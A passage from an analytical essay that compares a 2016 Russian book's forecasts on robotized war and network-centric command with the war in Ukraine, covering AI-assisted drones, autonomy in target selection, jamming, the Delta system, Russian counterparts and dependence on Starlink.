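Automated systems that follow one chosen vehicle for a few hundred metres also support the book's forecast that, in the short term, such systems would solve tasks only in a concrete tactical context. That forecast was easy to get right, and Bendett's comments to Jacobsen help explain the limit. He said Ukrainian operators worry about AI-enabled drones because these do not always adapt quickly to even minor changes on the battlefield, where a person's intuition often does better. More data may help. Ukraine said in December 2024 that it had collected about two million hours of battlefield video, or roughly 228 years, which developers can use to train such software.

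### What is known about particular drones

Most claims about individual systems come from their makers or from the army fighting against them. The V2U is the Russian drone that commentators mention most often. According to Bendett, Russia does not acknowledge it publicly, and outsiders know about it mainly from Ukrainian sources, who report American components and a dependence on Nvidia chips. Accounts of how the V2U chooses its targets therefore also come largely from Ukraine. Ukraine can examine wreckage, so its reports deserve some weight, but it also has reason to stress that Western chips are reaching Russian weapons.

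On the Ukrainian side, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) shows a soldier with the call sign Professor operating a Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone, from the company The Fourth Law, at a test site in central Ukraine. So even a drone chosen to illustrate the use of artificial intelligence has an operator.

Burenok describes two American systems that go further. One, the V-BAT, is a reconnaissance drone that can stay in the air for up to 11 hours. Its maker, Shield AI, says it resists Russian jamming and can work without GPS or communications. In August 2024 one reportedly flew about 100 km over Russian-held territory, found a Buk air-defence system, called in fire from a human HIMARS crew and returned to base. This is stronger evidence than the maker's claims, but it is a single flight, and Burenok's source is a Russian military website.

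The other system is the Bolt, a quadcopter from the American company Anduril that also comes in an armed version. The operator marks an area on a display, enters the details of the task and launches the drone. Its onboard software is supposed to recognise targets and complete the task even if the link fails. According to Burenok, the Bolt appeared on the battlefield in 2024, but his source is a news item about the product's presentation.

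Burenok gives no hit rate for any of these drones and does not say how many Ukraine received. He writes that the makers of all the drones he reviews announce autonomous control with artificial intelligence as a *prospect*. Bendett, who has no product to sell, described limited, small-scale use of autonomy by both sides in late 2025, with drones doing parts of a mission and people overseeing the decision to attack. Most drones on both sides remained under human control.

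### Choosing targets and flying in groups

A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person chooses the target. But software that can recognise a vehicle well enough to follow it can also flag vehicles as possible targets. If the operator no longer has to approve those targets, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon with hardly any change to the machine.

Some Ukrainian units seem to be close to that border, and a few may be over it. The title of Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* is a quotation that means roughly "found it, hit it, and already without the operator". A user quoted there is delighted that the software spots a target from a kilometre away, before he can see it himself, and then guides the drone. It is less clear whether he still has to approve the attack, which makes a large legal and moral difference.

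Other reports from 2026 are more restrained. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says that artificial intelligence helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Valle's article adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. A commander with his own soldiers near the target might well agree. Kakissis reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which suggests that he did not think it was generally doing so in October 2026.

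These reports suggest that some attacks used autonomous target selection but that people still choose most targets. Nobody has published a count of the autonomous attacks, so there could be a few or many.

There is less evidence of drones that coordinate with one another. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones flying preplanned routes may overwhelm an air defence, but they are a swarm in the technical sense only if they exchange information and adjust to one another. Bendett had seen no fully autonomous swarms by late 2025, only limited use of software such as Swarmer, which is designed to let several drones work as a group.

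Auterion's five quadcopters coordinated to some extent, flying in formation and attacking in turn, but the operator had divided up the targets for them. Russian designers had planned much the same arrangement years earlier. Thomas describes a Russian control system called Unikum, which by 2019 was meant to direct ten robots at once, assign their roles, send them to good positions and search for targets, while an operator remained responsible for the attack. Demidyuk told the 2016 round table that swarms of small combat drones were already in development and might cause trouble "in the near future", but ten years later they are still mostly in development.

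### Hijacked controls and the missing forecast of jamming

Putilin worried that an enemy might take over a robot's controls or put a virus into its artificial "brain". Jamming only partly bears this out, because it stops the pilot's commands from arriving but does not let the enemy fly the drone. False satellite signals come closer to what he feared, because they let the enemy influence where the drone goes without breaking into it.

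Each answer to jamming changes the danger of capture. A drone controlled by cable has no radio link for an enemy to take over. Terminal guidance needs no link at the end of the flight, but an enemy can mislead it by controlling what appears in front of the camera. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and what dummy targets can achieve against guidance software. A drone that hits a plywood gun is wasted even if its software worked as designed. Putilin's worry about capture remains reasonable, but deception currently seems the more practical threat.

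There is less evidence that Popov and Khamzatov expected jamming to push armies toward autonomy. Neither mentioned jamming in his round-table contribution. Khamzatov came closest when he spoke of "active opposition from the enemy" and said that artificial intelligence would need information about the enemy's countermeasures. But he seems to have assumed that communications would work. He said that robots could already coordinate over long distances through a network, and the obstacle he mentioned was the lack of common standards.

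Khamzatov gave cheaper computing as a reason for combat robots, and Postnikov gave the need to replace people in danger. Bendett adds that drone operators are safer if their drones need less control. None of these reasons is that a machine must act alone because the enemy will cut its link to the operator.

The summaries of the book also do not present jamming as the main pressure toward autonomy. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson report nothing about jamming from the pages on robots. They reproduce the book's list of future non-kinetic weapons, which are information, cognitive, psychopharmaceutical and cyber weapons. Electronic warfare might belong under "information", but it is not listed separately. When Popov and Khamzatov discussed how an opponent could neutralise even the most sophisticated weapons (pages 594 to 595), they had "contemporary social technologies" in mind. The 832-page book may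 well mention jamming somewhere, so it would be unfair to say that they overlooked it. But neither what scholars have reported from the book nor what both men said in 2016 shows that they foresaw this role for it.

This is a little surprising, because Persson notes that they cite the strategist Aleksandr Svechin on the need to plan according to the adversary's logic instead of one's own (page 155). An adversary who faces remote-controlled machines has an obvious interest in disrupting the remote control. By 2020 other Russian authors had made part of the connection between interference and autonomy. In an article summarised by Thomas, they expected onboard artificial intelligence to protect ground robots from interference, including viruses and false commands such as an order to self-destruct. Their concern was closer to Putilin's than to jamming, but they did treat enemy interference as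 a reason to make the robots smarter.

### Whether this is a robotized war

The war in Ukraine is clearly robotized in the everyday sense of the word. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line "increasingly held by machines", and few readers would ask whether a person is steering them. The word "autonomous" is used almost as loosely. Sierra, in the programme *Autonomous Ukraine*, credits "autonomous weapons" with a large part in preventing a Russian takeover, but also says that most of the drones still involve humans in the decision chain.

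Popov's definition gives a very different result because it requires both artificial intelligence and a high or full degree of independence. He did not say how much independence counts as high, but Khamzatov's list of what a combat robot needs software for offers a rough scale. Terminal guidance covers part of one of the list's ten stages, which run from receiving the mission, gathering information and planning to fighting, withdrawing, recovering and redeploying.

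| System | What people do | What the machine does | Robot by Popov's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone on radio or fibre-optic cable | Fly it and choose the target | Keeps itself stable and carries out commands | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Fly it to the area and choose the target | Steers the last stretch | No |
| Auterion's group of five | Choose five aim points and give the order | Fly in formation and steer the last 200 metres | No |
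| Basic Shahed-type drone | Choose the target and route before launch | Flies the route alone | No, because it is independent but has no artificial intelligence |
| Ground robot carrying supplies | Usually steer it throughout | Carries the load | No |
| Bolt, as Burenok describes it | Mark an area and set the task | Searches, recognises targets and completes the task | Probably, if it works as described |
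| V2U | Uncertain | Uses artificial intelligence, according to Ukrainian sources | Possibly |

Everything in the table would ordinarily be called part of a robotized war, except the Auterion demonstration, which took place in Maryland. Only the last two rows might meet Popov's test. The Shahed fails it because, although it can fly for hours without a person, it makes no judgement about what it sees. The guided FPV drone also fails, because it interprets an image only in the last few seconds of a flight that a person has directed.

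The strict definition also matches the view of Burenok, a senior Russian specialist. In a 2025 article, he treats battlefield robotization as a direction for future work and lists scientific problems that researchers have to solve first, although both armies were already using drones by the hundred thousand. Popov's remark that one could count real robots individually may no longer hold for the war in Ukraine, but the machines that meet his definition are still a very small part of what the two armies fly and drive.

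## Networks, AI in command and the organisation of troops

Robots in Popov's strict sense are still rare in Ukraine, but the networks that he and Khamzatov cared about more are widespread. The book expected networks to make command faster. Ukraine's Delta system is the best test of this because its main purpose is to pass sightings to someone who can shoot.

In 2014 the volunteer group Aerorozvidka was trying out reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists, but each sighting reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The group therefore made Delta, a shared digital map. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) write in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts at the front, that the Ukrainian army resisted it for years and kept to paper maps. The book's complaint about conservative military organisations evidently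 applies outside Russia too. Delta helped officers find weak points in the Russian columns near Kyiv in early 2022, though The Japan Times (2022) still described it as barely tested in battle that summer. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at all levels of the forces.

### From a sighting to a strike

In an article for the Modern War Institute, James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US command that supports Ukraine's forces, describes a strike through Delta. A reconnaissance drone sends live video to Vezha, Delta's video module. Avengers, an image-recognition program, flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the image, classifies the object as far as the evidence allows, and publishes it to the shared map with its coordinates, the time, the picture and the name of whoever reported it. Every unit with permission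 sees it at once. A strike crew checks whether it has the range, the explosive and the time. If the commander responsible for that area has delegated the decision in advance, the crew can attack without further approval while the reconnaissance drone keeps watching.

In the usual American procedure, by contrast, the report goes up through an intelligence section and a headquarters, and the order comes back down. Soldiers retype coordinates from one program into another, and the vehicle may drive off in the meantime.

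A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it once took at least 20 minutes from the report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds. In August 2026 it took three to five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* wrongly applied the newer figure to drone strikes. The officer gave no date for the slower time, and one battalion may not be typical. Méheut and Konovalova also write that Ukraine can hit anything that moves near the front "within seconds", but the strike they watched was slower. After a Russian soldier ran along a tree line, three attack drones were in the air within minutes, and the first one missed. A strike within seconds is presumably possible only when an armed drone is already overhead.

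The number of recorded strikes has also risen quickly. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) gives 105,798 for January 2026 and 200,218 for June, and *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives 257,264 for October. A hit does not necessarily destroy its target, and the total includes shelters and Russian drones. Ukraine also rewards units for the strikes they record. The increase could therefore come from more drones or better record-keeping as much as from faster command.

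Russia has achieved a similar time saving with a narrower tool. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two linked programs called Glaz and Groza. The drone operator marks a target with the crosshair. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. This cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, so the forecast of a shorter command cycle was right for both armies, though Popov and Khamzatov were not the only ones with the idea.

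### Russia's search for a Delta

Russia had worked toward a networked army from the top down since the early 2000s. It wrote standards for a single automated system to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and tried a tactical version in the Kavkaz 2016 exercise. Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia’s Path to Network-Centric Military Capability* (2020) treated the exercise as proof that the technology worked and soldiers could use it. CSIS reports that in the field the data links were unreliable, units could not connect consistently, and the system had little resistance to electronic warfare. The exercise was probably a poor test because nobody was trying to break the network as hard as Ukraine later did.

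Russian soldiers turned to civilian software, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted its own units, and in early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware was leaking users' locations. Around the same time Russian military scholars estimated that their army was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in managing drones.

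The official remedy is Svod, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025. According to www1.ru (2025), it should give everyone from platoon to formation the same maps, satellite images and reports, and was due in all groups of forces by September 2026 after a trial in one. CSIS is unsure whether Svod is a new design or a repackaged old one, and proposes to judge it by whether Russian units make decisions faster. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Méheut and Konovalova in August 2026 that Ukraine was still ahead. She also credits Russia with spreading software quickly once it finds something useful. Russia's artillery academy already teaches the Glaz and Groza software.

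### Dependence on Starlink

Delta and the Russian programs both need a connection, and for much of the war both armies got it from Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Baluyevsky and Pukhov call Starlink's mass use the main feature of the war's information environment. It reaches the lowest levels of command and lets a pilot fly even a small drone at theoretically unlimited range. They also say that Russia had to improvise because it was short of communications technology.

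Russian troops improvised partly by using Starlink without permission. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Russian drone unit Rubikon was hitting moving vehicles on Ukraine's main supply road in the western Donbas. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes an intercepted message from a Russian soldier: "All we've got left now are radios, cables and pigeons." Within weeks of the cutoff, a Ukrainian drone operator guessed that the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity, according to a BBC report carried by The Star (2026). OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that Russia began mass deliveries of replacement terminals to the front only four days after the cutoff.

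Ukraine also faced restrictions in October, when Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to disconnect its drones if they flew faster than 160 km/h. A day later the limit fell to 60–80 km/h, then rose again. Meduza reported that several operations failed. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, traced the order to the American government. Ukrainian drones could later fly at full speed again, but Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, reports that the 160 km/h limit returned on 12 November.

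Critics noted in 2016 that the book hardly considered a fight between two networked armies. The war exposed another danger, which neither the book nor its critics mentioned, that somebody else may own the network. Both armies lost connections in 2026 because of decisions made in the United States. Popov's demand for domestic hardware would have crippled Russia's drone production, but it therefore looks wiser for communications. An army can buy motors from another supplier, but it can't replace a satellite network in a few months. Russia is developing its own system, Rassvet. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian forces already use it over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*), although in September it still suffered from faulty satellites and a lack of ground terminals (Gutterman, *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And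 Threats On The Ground*).

### What AI does and what commanders decide

Artificial intelligence in these systems mostly sorts video. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, far more than any staff could watch. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the program flags harmless objects. If a strike takes three to five minutes, nearly all of that time is spent on people's decisions, weapon preparation and flight, so faster recognition would hardly shorten it. The benefit is that people can check a few flagged images instead of watching video for hours.

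The use of AI in planning is at an earlier stage. The Ukrainian ministry's AI centre has built an assistant called SPECTR, which answers commanders' questions using Delta's data. As of August 2026, commanders were soon to try it for planning attacks. Russian military writers want software that predicts the distance, speed and losses of an advance and offers alternative plans, but they insist that the commander should make the decision. Russian assessments rate the military's image recognition at six to nine on a nine-step scale of technical readiness, and its language processing at only one to three.

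CSIS cites a Russian analysis in which commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on documents. Administrative software could perhaps save them more time than AI that proposes battle plans. Ukraine has started with administrative software, replacing two paper report forms with a Delta module in early 2026.

All this fits the book's forecast about narrow tactical tasks. Delta covers the whole front, but its AI labels objects in particular videos, and people connect the labels to a plan. SPECTR might weaken that forecast if commanders start accepting its plans without much checking.

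### Whether authority moved down

The forecast of knowledge-centric war was that soldiers would have a shared picture of the situation and that command would become more decentralised as a result. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson describe articles from 2017 and 2018 in which other Russian theorists expected command to become more centralised.

The first half of this forecast came true in Ukraine. Delta runs on ordinary phones, tablets and laptops, and although permissions differ, a drone crew can see much of what its brigade sees. Some of this is what the book calls knowledge, not just information. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a Russian howitzer on the map, with a record of when it was first seen, how often Ukrainians had attacked it and which units had tried. The next crew can avoid repeating a method that has failed. It is less clear how much of this an infantryman in a forward position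 looks at.

Authority over strikes also moved down the chain of command. Andreasen writes that Ukrainian forces give much of it to the lowest level able to act, while higher headquarters can watch and redirect. He wants the American army to buy Delta, so he may be describing the better units.

But the same video also reaches higher commanders. At an assault regiment's command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the post's commander could see "who is where and doing what", while a duty officer with three headsets coordinated units on the ground. An officer who can watch a squad cross a field will be tempted to direct it. Live video has probably decentralised the decision to fire while also making it easier to control infantry closely. Popov and Khamzatov did not distinguish decisions to fire from decisions about directing infantry.

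Russia is a harder case for Popov's forecasts. Before the war, the Jamestown Foundation listed a lack of delegation and little individual initiative among the Russian army's lasting weaknesses. A Forbes analysis, reposted by MEXC, concludes that Svod may allow some tactical flexibility while keeping control centralised. If so, Russian platoons could receive the shared picture and still wait for orders, rather than act on their own as Popov forecast.

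The picture also has to be accurate, because a network passes on false reports as quickly as true ones. The same analysis repeats claims by Russian military bloggers that some officers send a few soldiers forward to plant flags and then film them by drone to suggest a successful assault. A Ukrainian observer cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that an army command investigated Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade and found that it had exaggerated the ground it held. On the Ukrainian side, President Zelenskyy has said that Russia manipulates information in Delta so that Ukraine's partners see advances that did not happen (Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances*).

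### Dispersed men and concentrated fire

Russian infantry has spread out, as the book's "swarming" units were supposed to. Baluyevsky and Pukhov describe scattered groups of two to four men who creep forward under camouflage and avoid firefights. These groups have trouble gathering quickly to fight because, according to both men, constant observation makes it impossible to concentrate forces secretly where an army wants to attack.

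Scattered units do concentrate their fire. When the first drone missed the running Russian soldier, the duty officer passed the soldier's position and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. Weapons from several places converged on one man for a few minutes and could then turn to other targets. This is fairly close to swarming as Popov and Khamzatov imagined it, except that the drones converge while the units stay in place, and a duty officer coordinates them instead of a strategic headquarters.

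Russia invaded with battalion tactical groups, which are fairly small mixed units, and went back to larger, Soviet-style regiments and divisions after their defeats near Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson, according to a Ukrainian general quoted in Militarnyi's *Focus on Drones and Ground Forces*. It is also adding drone specialists, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) lists planned drone battalions for divisions and brigades. Neither change matches the book's proposal for small elite units.

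The book's robotized infantry helicopter would have been a poor fit for this battlefield. It would have put ten people, as many as three to five of the present infantry groups, into one large and noisy target. It also could not have stayed at a distance as attack helicopters now do, because it had to land its soldiers. The book was right, at least, that ground vehicles were in trouble. Baluyevsky and Pukhov think that tanks have lost their role in breakthroughs, because an army that can see far and strike precisely has little need to drive up to its targets and shoot. They want instead an infantry fighting vehicle of 30 to 40 tonnes that is protected against drones but cheap enough to lose, and they praise the American Bradley. Soldiers would also advance on foot, on motorcycles or in light vehicles, depending on the situation.

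### The kind of war they expected

Popov and Khamzatov's forecast that a large conventional attack on Russia was unlikely has held. Ukraine's drone strikes and its 2024 incursion into the Kursk region were far smaller than the "ocean to ocean" attack they had in mind, though this doesn't prove that deterrence prevented such an attack.

Their advice to stay ready for a large war has held up better than the mainstream theory, described by the Jamestown Foundation, that wars between states would be short and sharp, with no time for mobilisation. Russia's invasion has become a war of attrition that has now lasted almost five years.

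The book's claims about non-military means were less accurate, including the idea that controlling the adversary would matter more than taking ground. Popov and Khamzatov listed Ukraine in 2014, with Iraq and Libya, as a state whose armed forces had not saved it. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces saved it by stopping the Russian columns outside Kyiv, and the two armies have fought over terrain ever since. Russian officers have faked the capture of villages, which suggests that terrain still matters.

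Popov and Khamzatov also advised using financial, economic, cyber or informational measures against the sponsor of a conflict before using force. The Starshield limits of October 2026 showed that a non-military measure can make military operations fail. But the sponsor imposed the limits on the army it was supporting, which is nearly the reverse of what the book recommended.
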